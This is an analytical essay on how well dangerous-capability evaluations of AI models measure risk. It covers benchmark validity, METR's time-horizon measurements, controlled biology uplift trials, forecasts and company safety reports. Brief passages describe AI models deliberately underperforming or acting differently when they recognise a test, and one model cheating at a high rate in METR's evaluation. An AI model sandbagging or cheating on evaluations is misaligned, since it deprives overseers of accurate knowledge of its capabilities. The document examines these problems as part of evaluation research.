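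Similarly, the virology score directly supports the claim that o3 outscored most of the experts on their questions. The claim that o3 had expert-level knowledge of virology laboratory work also depends on the first two inferences in the table, and the claim about attacks depends on all eight. *Beam Model Technical Report* makes the middle claim, which is about as much as the evidence allows. It describes the test as a measure of risk-relevant knowledge, not of the ability to carry out misuse from start to finish.

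Salaudeen and colleagues argue against discarding imperfect tests, because a test that cannot support a broad claim may still support a modest one. They think critics are wrong to conclude that a test is uninformative just because it does not measure reasoning. *Validating Claims About AI* (Stanford HAI, 2025), by four members of the team, adapts the method for policymakers. It suggests asking exactly what someone is claiming, what the tester tested, and whether the two match. It also shows how people use GPQA, a respected set of difficult science questions, to support inflated claims about reasoning. Article 51 of the European Union's AI Act mentions benchmarks as indicators for deciding which models pose systemic risk and so carry extra obligations. Salaudeen and colleagues warn that invalid tests could make this classification meaningless.

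### How often researchers check validity

Bean and colleagues provide the best evidence on how common these problems are. They screened 46,114 papers from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing, using keywords, a language model and manual checks, to find the 445 that introduced a new or substantially changed benchmark for language models. Twenty-nine experts then reviewed those papers.

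Most of the papers (78.2%) defined what they were trying to measure, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested, meaning that the concept has several possible definitions or no clear one, as with "harmlessness". Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Only 53.4% of the papers gave any evidence of construct validity, even though the reviewers generously accepted a suggestion that the benchmark's design captured users' intentions better. Of the papers, 32.4% compared models with people and 31.2% compared the benchmark with a more realistic setting.

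Just 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing results. This matters for small question sets. A score of 50% on the 107 text-only virology questions has a margin of error of nine to ten percentage points in either direction, so a gap of a few points between two models could easily be luck.

These percentages are approximate, because two reviewers who independently examined 46 of the papers agreed only moderately (a kappa of 0.52). The sample covers conference papers about benchmarks in general, while developers publish many of their dangerous capability evaluations in company reports. The review therefore shows that weak validity evidence is normal in the field that supplies the methods for these evaluations, but not whether the evaluations themselves are better or worse than average.

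The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models for dangerous capabilities, is one of the institutions behind the review, and the reviewers built on Raji and colleagues' definition of a benchmark. By then, the safety community was using an argument from AI ethics to check the quality of its own work.

### Tests that track general ability

Safety researchers produced the best-known evidence of poor discriminant validity. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Richard Ren and colleagues, many of them from the Center for AI Safety, combined each model's results on ordinary benchmarks into a single general capability score, then checked how closely safety benchmark scores correlated with that score. Many correlated closely, so a developer could raise a model's "safety" score by making the model larger and advertise the result as progress on safety. The models studied are long out of date,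 but anyone can repeat the method on newer ones.

A strong correlation between a dangerous capability evaluation and general ability is hard to interpret. A more capable model may really be better at virology, in which case its scores on virology and general tests should rise together. The correlation becomes a problem when a developer says the virology test shows something specific about biological risk, because a general exam would have given nearly the same result. A direct check would be to train two otherwise similar models, one of them without virology papers. If the test measures virology ability, the model trained without those papers should score much lower on it but about the same on general tests.

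Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, found a related problem in applying factor analysis to results from a public leaderboard. Psychologists often use this statistical method to look for a few underlying abilities behind many test scores. Here it produced one dominant factor that seemed to be little more than a stand-in for model size. A version that separately accounted for size fitted the data better and no longer produced that factor.

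This complicates the nomological account because, if larger models do better at nearly everything, almost any network of related abilities that predicts positive correlations between test scores will look correct. Freiesleben points out that the same models, unlike human volunteers, can easily be tested on many more tasks. More tasks will help only if testers also separate out the effect of size.

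### Doubts within the safety community

Some of the harshest critics of dangerous capability evaluations take catastrophic risk very seriously. *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Berkeley organisation that has long warned about humans losing control of AI. Barnett and Thiergart point out that when a model fails proxy tasks, which are safer substitutes for a dangerous task, people tend to assume the model is safe to release.

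That reassurance depends on assumptions that developers often leave unstated. Testers must have thought of every relevant route to harm. The proxy must test an ability that the dangerous task requires. Elicitation must also have been good enough. Otherwise, the result may be a false negative, in which testers wrongly conclude that a model cannot do something, as Larch's engineers might have if they had stopped on the first day.

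Barnett and Thiergart think developers might be able to justify these assumptions for misuse by people, provided testers understand the threat as well as the attackers do. They are much more pessimistic about AI systems that cause harm on their own initiative. Such a system might find a route that no human considered, or do badly on the test on purpose. A model that recognises a test can behave differently from how it would in use, so even a well-designed task may produce a wrong result.

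To predict what future models will do, developers often test for precursor abilities, simpler skills that they expect to appear before the dangerous one. This works only if the precursor appears first, and early enough for someone to notice it and stop development. Barnett and Thiergart say nobody can yet rigorously justify either assumption. They want regulators to make developers publish their assumptions and defend them, with outside experts reviewing the defence, and to halt development if the defence is inadequate.

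Many AI ethics researchers would reject that remedy, or at least the fears behind it, but their own diagnosis is similar. Ethics critics tend to worry mainly that a high score exaggerates the danger, whereas Barnett and Thiergart worry mainly that a low score conceals it.

### Capabilities that have become harder to measure

These problems are hard even for careful testers such as METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. METR pays skilled professionals to do tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, records how long they take, and gives the same tasks to AI agents. It then fits a curve that predicts an agent's chance of success from the human time. A model's 50% time horizon is the human time at which the predicted chance of success is 50%. A model with a two-hour horizon should succeed about half the time on tasks that take a person two hours, however long the model itself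 takes. METR prioritizes models whose results will help people assess the risk of AI acting autonomously.

By early 2026, METR's task set was close to saturation, with few tasks left that models failed. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated time horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval was wide because there were too few long tasks, and METR had often guessed how long they took humans instead of measuring it. Since May 2026, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* has warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with METR's existing tasks.

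METR responded with harder tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that abilities relevant to AI research are improving rapidly but also getting harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's original results had shown horizons doubling every four months, and that models are still improving quickly on tasks with checkable answers. METR also asked models to design new AI evaluations, a task without checkable answers, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. Yet within a year the newest models had moved from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar" on that kind of task. Measuring performance on such tasks requires expert judges, who are slow, expensive and liable to disagree. Matt Putz, a METR researcher,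 expects trends on these tasks to remain hard to establish.

Outsiders have also asked whether human time is a good measure of difficulty for an AI. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without METR's assumption that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty for the AI systems hardly rose between tasks that take humans two minutes and tasks that take them 30. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis on LessWrong, found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation tried. But a plausible systematic error in the human times could make the horizons themselves 2.3 times too high or too low. The speed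 of progress is thus better established than the level any one model has reached, and a capability threshold depends on that level.

METR's errors can make a model's horizon too long or too short. Its contractors know less about a task's background than someone who does the work every day, so they take longer, which makes the horizon longer than it would be if measured against experienced staff. But METR averages only successful attempts, and when ErnestScribbler accounted for failures, horizons rose by 28% to 47%. Cheating can move a result either way. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, it detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same basic agent software, and the model's horizon depended heavily on how the testers detected and treated those attempts.

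The largest dispute is about ecological validity, meaning how well the test tasks represent real work. METR acknowledges that its tasks are "cleaner" than most paid work, with clear instructions and automatic scoring. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared time horizons based on benchmarks with figures that OpenAI and Google published about work inside their own companies. At an 80% success rate, the benchmark-based horizons were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. The exact ratios are unreliable because Naam derived these horizons from an index of other benchmarks and the companies' tasks differ from METR's. But a gap that large is still good evidence that a 12-hour horizon does not correspond to 12 hours of ordinary office work.

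A 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a person, that a system completes half the time. How well it indicates danger depends partly on how easily someone can try again after a failure. An employer needs a system that is right most of the time, but someone attacking a computer network can often retry and may need to succeed only once, so the 50% horizon may understate the danger. Someone growing a virus loses weeks of work and materials with each failure, so reliability matters much more, and the same score can overstate the danger.

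### When a weak test can rule danger out

Defenders of dangerous capability evaluations have a good reply to many of these objections. A test can be useful without reproducing an attack. If a model cannot explain how to keep cells alive, it will not guide a novice through growing a virus, and evaluators can find that out without a realistic simulation of bioterrorism.

The logic works when the proxy is necessary for the dangerous task, as Barnett and Thiergart require. If every model that can do the dangerous task can also pass the proxy, then a model that fails the proxy cannot do the dangerous task. In practice the connection is a matter of probability. By Bayes' rule, the chance that a model is dangerous after it fails a test is

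P(dangerous | fails) = P(fails | dangerous) × P(dangerous) ÷ P(fails).

Suppose that before testing, Larch sees a 20% chance that its model could guide a novice to success. A model with that ability would fail the test 5% of the time, and a model without it 90% of the time. If the model fails, the chance that it is dangerous drops to about 1.4%, which is reassuring even though the test is imperfect. But if poor elicitation makes dangerous models fail 40% of the time, the chance after a failure is still 10%. A pass can also become uninformative, once the test is so easy for modern models that 90% of harmless ones pass it. If dangerous models still pass 95% of the time, a pass then raises Larch's estimate only from 20% to 21%.

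An easy test of a basic skill is the best kind for ruling danger out, because a dangerous model would almost certainly pass it. A very hard test is better for showing that a model is dangerous. The Virology Capabilities Test is very hard, so a low score on it is weak reassurance, since a model that scores 20% is doing about as well as the experts. To rule danger out with this test, a developer would need the model to score far below the experts, and would have to show that users could not raise the score later with better tools or further training. David Krueger's remark that existing tests can show danger but not safety is fair for tests like this one, but it does not necessarily hold for tests of a basic skill that a model would need to advise an attacker.

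This defence was most useful when models still failed the tests. Leading models have outscored experts on the virology test since 2025, so their developers can no longer cite low scores as a reason for confidence. They now have to show that a later inference fails, for example that novices cannot turn the model's advice into laboratory work, and they cannot settle that with more question sets.

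## Controlled trials of AI help in biology

Controlled trials can test whether novices can use a model's advice and whether they do better with it than with the internet alone. Two studies from February 2026 seem to contradict each other. In one, novices with AI were no more likely than other novices to finish a long piece of laboratory work. In the other, novices with AI were about four times as accurate as other novices on biology problems done at a computer.

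### What critics wanted to see

Both studies bear on an earlier published criticism. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, December 2024) reviewed the public evidence that AI could make a biological attack more likely. Its 13 authors came from the AI developers Cohere and Mistral, the Ada Lovelace Institute (a British body that studies AI and society) and several universities. They asked whether anyone had a sound threat model for AI and biology, and whether anyone had tested one properly. They looked at language models, which might help someone plan an attack, and specialised biological tools, which might help someone design a worse pathogen, and concluded that neither posed an immediate risk.

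Researchers reviewing the evidence found four studies of language models with human participants. In the earliest, from 2023, small groups of students with no scientific training used chatbots to plan an attack. Those who ran the study concluded that chatbots would make pandemic pathogens widely accessible, but they had not checked what the students could have found with a search engine. RAND, with 45 participants, and OpenAI, with 100, later ran studies that included internet-only groups, and neither found statistically significant uplift. Anthropic reported "minor uplift" from its Claude 3 model but did not say how many people took part.

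All four studies tested planning and information gathering, not laboratory work. Peppin and colleagues pointed out that an attacker also needs materials, equipment and practical skill, and that nobody had studied how better information affects those later steps. They asked for research on the whole chain from intention to release, with proper control groups and realistic conditions.

They were right that the tests were weak, but they drew too strong a conclusion about the risk. They inferred from the lack of significant results that language models did not meaningfully increase the danger, although studies of that size could easily have missed a real effect. The much better trial that followed has the same problem.

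### Eight weeks in a laboratory

Active Site, an American research non-profit, ran the largest public trial of AI help with hands-on biology, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The researchers recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, with at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. Between June and August 2025, participants attended up to 39 four-hour sessions. They had a fully equipped laboratory and a list of goals, but no instructions on how to reach them.

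The researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to have access to the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to have the internet alone. Everyone had four hours of training in using AI before learning which group they were in. The models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions, so those filters cannot explain the result. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

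The core workflow consisted of three of the five tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus that cannot reproduce by itself. Together, these tasks stood in for building a virus from its genetic sequence. Hong and colleagues registered in advance that their main outcome would be the share of people who completed all three. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* gives the rates for each task.

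| Task | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid (warm-up) | 82% | 78% |
| Growing cells (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Producing the virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring genetic material (extension) | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |

Four people with AI and five without completed the core workflow. The risk ratio, which is the success rate with AI divided by the rate without it, was 0.79 (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62). The data are therefore compatible with AI cutting the success rate by three quarters or multiplying it by more than two and a half.

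Chance strongly influenced this outcome. In the AI group, 12 people assembled the DNA and 14 produced the virus, but only four completed every core task. In the internet group, 14 assembled the DNA, nine produced the virus, and five completed them all. If two more of the people who produced the virus in the AI group had also assembled the DNA, that group would have done better than the internet group.

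Other measures suggested that AI helped. People with AI succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner than people without it, and more of them reached each of 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. These 21 results are not independent, because the steps in each task follow one another and an early lead can show up again at every later step. Using a statistical model that allowed for this ordering, the researchers estimated the probability that AI helped people progress at between 81% and 96%, depending on the task.

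Hong and colleagues also pooled all five tasks in a single model, which used the results from each task to inform the estimates for the others and accounted for differences in participants' ability. They estimated that AI makes success 1.42 times as likely on a typical task of this kind, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62, and 1.32 times as likely on the core workflow. (The upper limit matches the one for the main outcome by coincidence.) These are the best available estimates of the effect, but they deserve less weight than a pre-registered result because the researchers decided to pool the tasks after seeing how few people had succeeded. The estimate for a typical task is also weakly supported because it is based on only five tasks.

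### Why "no significant difference" does not mean "no effect"

A trial that is too small can miss a real effect. A trial's power is the chance that it will detect an effect of a given size, and anyone can estimate this trial's power.

Suppose AI really doubles the success rate, from 6.6% to 13.2%, and each group has 76 people. Call the two rates p₀ and p₁, and the group size n. The standard error of the difference between the groups, a measure of how much it varies by luck, is

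√[p₀(1 − p₀)/n + p₁(1 − p₁)/n] ≈ 0.048.

The trial used a one-sided test, which can detect only a benefit from AI. At the usual 5% level, a difference is significant if it is larger than about 1.645 standard errors, or eight percentage points. A true doubling would be a difference of only 6.6 points, so by this approximation the result would be significant about 39% of the time. Fisher's exact test, which Hong and colleagues used, is stricter when counts are small, and it lowers the chance of detecting a doubling to roughly 30%.

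The internet group had five successes. For a statistically significant difference, the AI group would have needed 13, a rate more than two and a half times as high. The researchers would have needed about 250 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of the success rate.

Hong and colleagues had expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to finish, and at those rates about 75 people per group would have given the trial enough power. The work turned out to be much harder than pilot tests and expert advice had suggested. The researchers acknowledge that the trial was underpowered, and they calculate that it had 36% power to detect an effect slightly smaller than a doubling.

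The result is still evidence, and it is stronger evidence against large effects than against small ones. Nine people finished the workflow, four of them with AI. If AI made no difference, each finisher would be about equally likely to come from either group, and the chance that exactly four of the nine had AI would be about 24%. If AI doubled the success rate, about two-thirds of finishers should have had AI, and the chance of exactly four would be about 10%. If AI quadrupled the rate, that chance would be less than 2%. Someone who initially thought no effect and a doubling were equally likely should now put the probability of no effect at about 70%. The same person should almost rule out a fourfold increase, at least for mid-2025 models used by people like these.

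An earlier pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory, an American government weapons and science laboratory, was far smaller. Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, asked ten employees with no laboratory experience to make bacteria produce a harmless protein. On the first attempt, three of the five people using OpenAI's o1 model succeeded, compared with one of the five who had only the internet. If AI made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large in AI's favour about a quarter of the time. The results after a second attempt are unclear, because the paper reports one more success in the internet group, which would make two, but gives the group's total as three. Experts also helped participants who got stuck, which would tend to hide any difference between the groups.

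Romero-Severson and colleagues concluded that uplift studies should give up on statistical significance and concentrate on detailed records of how people use AI. In their own early sessions, for example, they observed that a version of ChatGPT that accepted video and audio kept telling volunteers to press a red button that their equipment did not have. Such observations help explain how AI helps or hinders people, but not how much difference it makes overall. Companies and governments also want to know the overall effect, and measuring it requires more than ten participants.

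### Better answers at a computer

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) measured uplift without laboratory work. The researchers, mainly from the AI data company Scale AI and SecureBio, gave novices eight sets of biology problems, including the Virology Capabilities Test. Participants with AI could use several models and compare their answers, and they could work for up to 13 hours on the most involved tasks. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Four of the problem sets had scores from experts who used the internet but not AI, and novices with AI outscored those experts on three.

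The effect is large enough to be hard to explain away completely, but the samples were small and the study combined two designs. Ten people without scientific backgrounds answered the written questions, switching between AI and internet-only work from one task to the next. Another 47 people with technical backgrounds did the programming tasks. Most did only one task, and each person stayed in one group. Switching let the study compare each person with themselves, but ten people cannot represent novices in general, however many questions they answer. Some participants also had experience testing language models or writing prompts for them.

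The way participants were paid may also have inflated the ratio. Most people doing the written tasks were staff who earned an hourly wage with no reward for correct answers, so the internet-only participants had little reason to spend hours looking for an answer that a model could supply in a minute. Zhang and colleagues saw the arrangement as a safeguard because it also gave these participants little reason to cheat by using AI. The comparison with experts is rough too, since experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question while the study aimed to give novices ample time.

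A more important limitation is that the models alone often outscored the novices using them. On a multiple-choice virology question, a novice can do well by copying the model's answer. The study therefore provides good evidence that novices can get correct answers from a model, which was not guaranteed, but almost no evidence that they could act on those answers. Larch's invented graduates had the same problem when they overruled a model's correct answers.

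This removes most of the apparent conflict with the Active Site trial. Success in the computer study meant giving the right answer, whereas an answer helped in the laboratory only if the participant asked the right question, recognised good advice, carried it out by hand and noticed when something had gone wrong. A large gain in accuracy can therefore produce a much smaller gain in laboratory success. The two studies also used many of the same models, so model quality is unlikely to explain much of the gap.

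The novices in the computer study used models with ordinary safeguards, and 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty getting information relevant to misuse. Safeguards on 2025 models were apparently a weak barrier to such information.

### Why AI did not help more in the laboratory

Many people read the Active Site result as proof that biology depends on tacit knowledge, which people learn by doing and cannot easily pick up from text. If so, better models might not help novices much. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans tested this explanation in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (November 2026), a joint project of SecureBio and RAND, by reviewing the participants' laboratory notebooks and conversations with the models.

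They concentrated on the DNA assembly task, which began with planning at a computer. Participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA from a collection and a suitable method for joining them. In the original analysis, 56 of the 77 people in the AI group requested the correct materials, but only 12 of those 56 produced the right DNA, which looked like a failure of hands-on skill.

But many of the 56 had requested several pieces, some right and some wrong, and then used the wrong ones. Rodriguez and colleagues checked what people used in their final attempt and found that 27 had worked with a wrong combination and four more had chosen a method that could not work. Only 29 people had a plan that could have succeeded. Counting only those 29, of whom 12 succeeded, raises the success rate for the hands-on part from 21% to 41%.

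The models had often caused these mistakes by suggesting wrong sequences and materials, as Hong and colleagues had already noticed. Based on the reanalysis, if better advice had given all 60 people who requested materials a workable plan, and 41% of them had then succeeded, about 25 people would have made the DNA instead of 12. That estimate is probably too high, since people who found a good plan despite bad advice may also have been more careful in the laboratory. The figures also cover only the AI group, so they help explain why its members failed but don't show how the models' advice compared with what people found on the internet.

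Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the important mistakes and handle badly written questions much better, so the researchers expect future trials to find more uplift. This prediction is reasonable, but it comes from studying the models' advice rather than watching people use it. A novice with a correct plan would still have to grow cells and produce the virus. With the older models, 12 of the 77 people in the AI group solved the DNA problem, but only four finished the core workflow.

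Participants were also limited by how they used the models. About 40% of the AI group never showed a model a picture, although photographs can help show why an experiment failed. People who used the models more were not significantly more successful at growing cells, the only task with enough successes to check. Both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource. Over the eight weeks, AI users became less convinced that the models were helping them, while people without AI became more convinced that it would have helped.

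### What forecasters expected

Before anyone knew the results, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 77 people to predict them: 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virologists and 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions). In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues report that the median forecaster expected 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group to complete the core workflow. The superforecasters came closest, with medians of 8% and 16%. The virologists were furthest off, with medians of 30% and 40%, although with so few of them this could be chance.

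These predictions are good evidence that informed people overestimated what novices with AI could do in mid-2025. Four of the 77 people in the AI group succeeded, so the true rate for that group is unlikely to be above about 13%, and the forecast of 27% was much too high. The forecasters clearly underestimated how hard the work was. They may still have been right about how much AI helps, because the 2.25-fold increase they predicted, from 12% to 27%, lies inside the trial's confidence interval.

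Parry and colleagues also asked forecasters to estimate the chance of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 that kills at least 100,000 people or does $1 trillion in damage. Among the 65 who answered again after seeing the results, the median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Twenty-six people lowered their estimates, 30 did not change them and nine raised them. Most people's views changed little or not at all, which is appropriate because the result was uncertain and concerned only one of the many steps that lead to an outbreak.

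They then estimated the outbreak risk if a future trial found that 25% of the AI group succeeded and only 5% of the internet group did. Their median estimate was 0.7%, so they thought a fivefold improvement in novices' success would roughly double the risk. Their estimate may have risen less than fivefold partly because the question also covered accidents such as laboratory leaks, which have little to do with whether AI can teach a novice.

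The median forecast was that 7% of the AI group would succeed if the trial were repeated with 2026 models, rising to 11% in 2030. The forecasters had not seen the reanalysis, so they may have attributed too much of the failure to participants' poor manual skills and too little to bad advice.

### Tests with 2026 models

As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published a laboratory trial of novices using 2026 models, although Active Site has said it will repeat its trial. Luca Righetti, one of that trial's senior authors, explains part of the delay in an article for METR. The trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year, and four new frontier models came out during the eight weeks of laboratory work. Companies usually have only days or weeks between finishing a model and planning its release. Righetti suggests running trials about twice a year, alongside cheaper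 tests of each model. That would be useful, but developers would still have begun replacing the tested models by the time each result came out.

Some smaller studies have tested newer models without laboratory work. Anthropic described one in April 2026 in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, its report on tests of that model. The company asked biologists with PhDs to write a complete plan for recovering a virus from synthetic DNA, and counted errors serious enough to guarantee failure, up to a maximum of 18. Twelve people with Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 such errors, and ten with the earlier Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 6.6. The Mythos group also did significantly better than six people who had only the internet. But every plan, in all three groups, was incomplete and would have failed in practice.

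The differences between models in this study are less certain than they look. People using the older Opus 4.5 had averaged 5.6 errors, fewer than those using its successor. The Opus 4.5 group had four days instead of three, although everyone had the same 16 working hours. Small groups and changing conditions can produce reversals like this, so the drop to 4.3 may exaggerate the real improvement. Mythos Preview working alone averaged 4.0 errors, about the same as the biologists who used it, so adding a person did not noticeably improve on the model's own work. The computer study with novices had the same result.

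Later exercises tested whether AI lets general biologists do the work of specialists. Small teams each designed a plan to defend crops against an engineered plant disease, and outside experts graded the plans. In June 2026, Anthropic found that with Claude Mythos 5, teams of general biologists outscored teams with specialists in plant disease. In September, with Claude Mythos 5.1, it found that the specialist teams came out slightly ahead. This reversal is unsurprising with only two specialist teams and three general ones. The graders in the later exercise could not reliably tell the two kinds of team apart, which suggests that general biologists with AI can get close to specialists in planning. But all five teams had AI, so the exercise cannot show how much the model narrowed the gap. Anthropic also acknowledged in the June document that it could not check in a laboratory whether the designs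 would work.

### Novices and experts

Some biosecurity researchers think these trials should have studied experts rather than novices, because an expert knows what to ask, notices bad advice and already has the practical skills that most of Active Site's participants lacked. An expert may be missing only one piece of knowledge, which a model could supply. If so, AI would make experts more dangerous well before it could guide a beginner through the whole process, and a developer that waited for novices to succeed would react too late.

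Some evidence supports this. In the September exercise, Anthropic observed that people who knew how to challenge the model caught more of its errors, while others carried them forward. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese group that tried to make biological weapons in the 1990s, had members with scientific training. The five worrying cases that Anthropic disclosed in September 2026 all involved scientists, according to Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*.

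The case for studying novices is that they far outnumber experts. Peppin and colleagues cite estimates that only about 30,000 people worldwide have the skills and access to materials needed for an attack. Few people in any group want to commit mass murder, so a group this small probably contains very few who would try. If AI gave the same ability to one adult in 10,000, more than half a million people would join that group. Even a low success rate among novices could therefore matter more than a large improvement among experts.

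Whether novices or experts matter more depends on how many people in each group would attempt an attack, how likely they are to succeed, and how much AI changes those odds. The trials provide evidence only on the last of these and, for experts, only from written exercises. Tests with experts would probably give an earlier warning, while tests with novices would show when the number of people capable of an attack had begun to grow quickly.

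Trials with experts are harder to run. Righetti notes that experts are difficult to recruit, that success is hard to define when the work is new, and that research on dangerous subjects needs closer oversight. Experts also vary far more than novices, so researchers would need large groups or would have to compare each person's work with and without AI. The published trials of laboratory work have all used novices so far, leaving a large gap in the evidence about experts, the group some biosecurity researchers worry about most.

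### What each community can fairly claim

The Active Site trial gives critics in the AI ethics community a fair argument against treating a virology score as a measure of what novices can do. Almost all of its participants failed, even though they used models that had outscored virologists, with the filters off. Experts in biosecurity and virology had expected much more, which is a reason to ask for evidence when experts predict disaster. But the trial doesn't show that AI is no help to a would-be attacker. It was too small to rule out a doubling of the success rate, and its other measures mostly point to modest help.

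Safety researchers can fairly say that novices get much better answers with AI, that mid-2025 models probably gave some help in the laboratory, and that bad advice accounted for part of the failure. That part should shrink as models improve. But the 4.16 figure does not measure an increase in the chance of an attack, and the better advice models now give may not produce large uplift in the next laboratory trial.

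The trial gives a developer releasing a model in late 2026 little evidence either way about whether its model is safe. The developer cannot cite the four successes among 77 people as evidence of safety, because the models those people used often gave wrong advice about which DNA to use. It would need to show that novices still fail when the advice is correct.

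## Company reports and the incentive to exaggerate or understate

Laboratory trials are slow and rare, so for most new models the public evidence about dangerous capabilities comes from the companies that want to sell them. Companies publish most of this evidence in the system cards that accompany new models. They set their capability thresholds in safety frameworks, the policies that explain what they will do if a model becomes too dangerous. Many AI ethics researchers suspect companies of exaggerating the danger in these documents. A senior Anthropic employee who helped write the company's framework has described strong pressure to understate it.

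### Danger as advertising

When a company warns that its model could help someone build a weapon, it also tells people how capable the model is. That may attract customers and lead investors to pay more for a share of the company. Lawmakers may respond with rules that a large company can afford to follow but a small rival cannot.

Even a safeguard can make a model seem powerful. Anthropic built a filter to stop its Claude models from helping anyone make a nuclear weapon. Heidy Khlaaf, who has a background in nuclear safety, is chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry. In AI Now Institute's *Anthropic Has a Plan to Keep Its AI From Building a Nuclear Weapon*, she dismissed the filter as security theatre. She argued that if Claude's training data contained no nuclear secrets, it has none to reveal. The filter could still lead people to think Claude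 has such secrets.

The hype argument also has supporters in effective altruism, the movement that helped build the AI safety community. *Against Credulous AI Hype*, a post on the movement's main forum, urges readers to treat system cards as advertising, because each major release represents billions of dollars of spending and might attract billions more. It raises the possibility that Anthropic publicised Claude Mythos Preview without releasing it because the model was not ready and the company was about to sell shares. One commenter replied that telling business customers your product may be extremely dangerous is an unusual way to sell it. The commenter also pointed out that Anthropic admits mistakes that outsiders would have struggled to find, such as accidentally training against a model's written reasoning.

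Companies use dangerous capability evaluations in their public relations. When the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned and accused Anthropic and OpenAI of racing irresponsibly towards superintelligence, Anthropic cited its tests and its safety policy in its defence, according to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*. In this case, the tests helped the company look careful rather than making its models look frightening.

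Developers have commercial reasons to sound calm as well as alarming, because a reputation for danger can also hurt their business. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) reports that in June 2026 the US Commerce Department, citing national security, ordered Anthropic to suspend its new Fable 5 model within days of its release. The index's reviewers criticised leaders at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI for reassuring public messages that did not match their companies' conduct.

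### From a motive to a false result

People who make the hype argument often treat three claims as one: that developers gain from sounding alarming, that this affects what they report, and that their reports are therefore false. There is good reason to believe that developers can gain. To show that this affects their reports, a critic has to find choices that favoured the company, such as which tests it ran, which it dropped and which figure it publicised. Showing that a result is false requires evidence about the model itself, such as results from repeating the test.

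Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 30% chance that Larch, the invented company, has a model that could guide a novice through growing a virus. An honest Larch would announce this danger 90% of the time if it were real and 10% of the time if it were not. By Bayes' rule, an announcement should then raise the outsider's estimate to 79%. If Larch wanted publicity and would announce an unreal danger half the time, the estimate should rise only to 44%. If Larch would announce the danger 90% of the time either way, the estimate should stay at 30%. Exaggeration makes the announcement less informative, but the announcement would be evidence that the model is harmless only if Larch announced the danger more often when it was not real than when it was.

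The forum post does identify some choices that could bias what readers see. When Claude Opus 4.7 did worse on a test of handling long documents, Anthropic published the score but said it was phasing the test out. Dropping such tests would hide similar declines in future. The post also complains that people repeated a striking figure about hacking without mentioning that it depended on favourable conditions. But Anthropic had published the much lower figure for harder conditions, so other people did most of the selective reporting.

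Commercial motives can also be used to explain too much. The AI Now Institute reports that when Anthropic weakened its safety policy in February 2026, Khlaaf commented that the company was dropping a "veneer of safety" to show that it was "open for business". She may be right that Anthropic's commercial interests had changed. But if warnings about danger and weaker promises about danger are both marketing, then the motive is compatible with almost anything a company does and cannot show which of its results are wrong.

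### The pressure to stay below the line

A developer that sets its own capability thresholds has an incentive to find that its models have not crossed them, because crossing one means expensive safeguards or a delayed release. Larch set its threshold at 55, and graduates using its model averaged 58. Larch could have reported a result below the threshold without falsifying anything, by ending elicitation after the first day or by redefining the threshold as the score of virologists who also had internet access.

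Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewriting of Anthropic's policy, writes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that he felt "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems to lack relevant capabilities". He explains that under the old policy, finding that a model had crossed one of the two highest thresholds would have required Anthropic to pause or slow down even if its rivals did not. He does not believe that Anthropic made unreasonable decisions.

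Karnofsky's admission is valuable testimony because he worked on the policy full-time and it does not flatter his employer. But he was also arguing for removing the requirement that created the pressure, so he had a reason to emphasise that pressure. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund also conclude that the old policy gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a high threshold.

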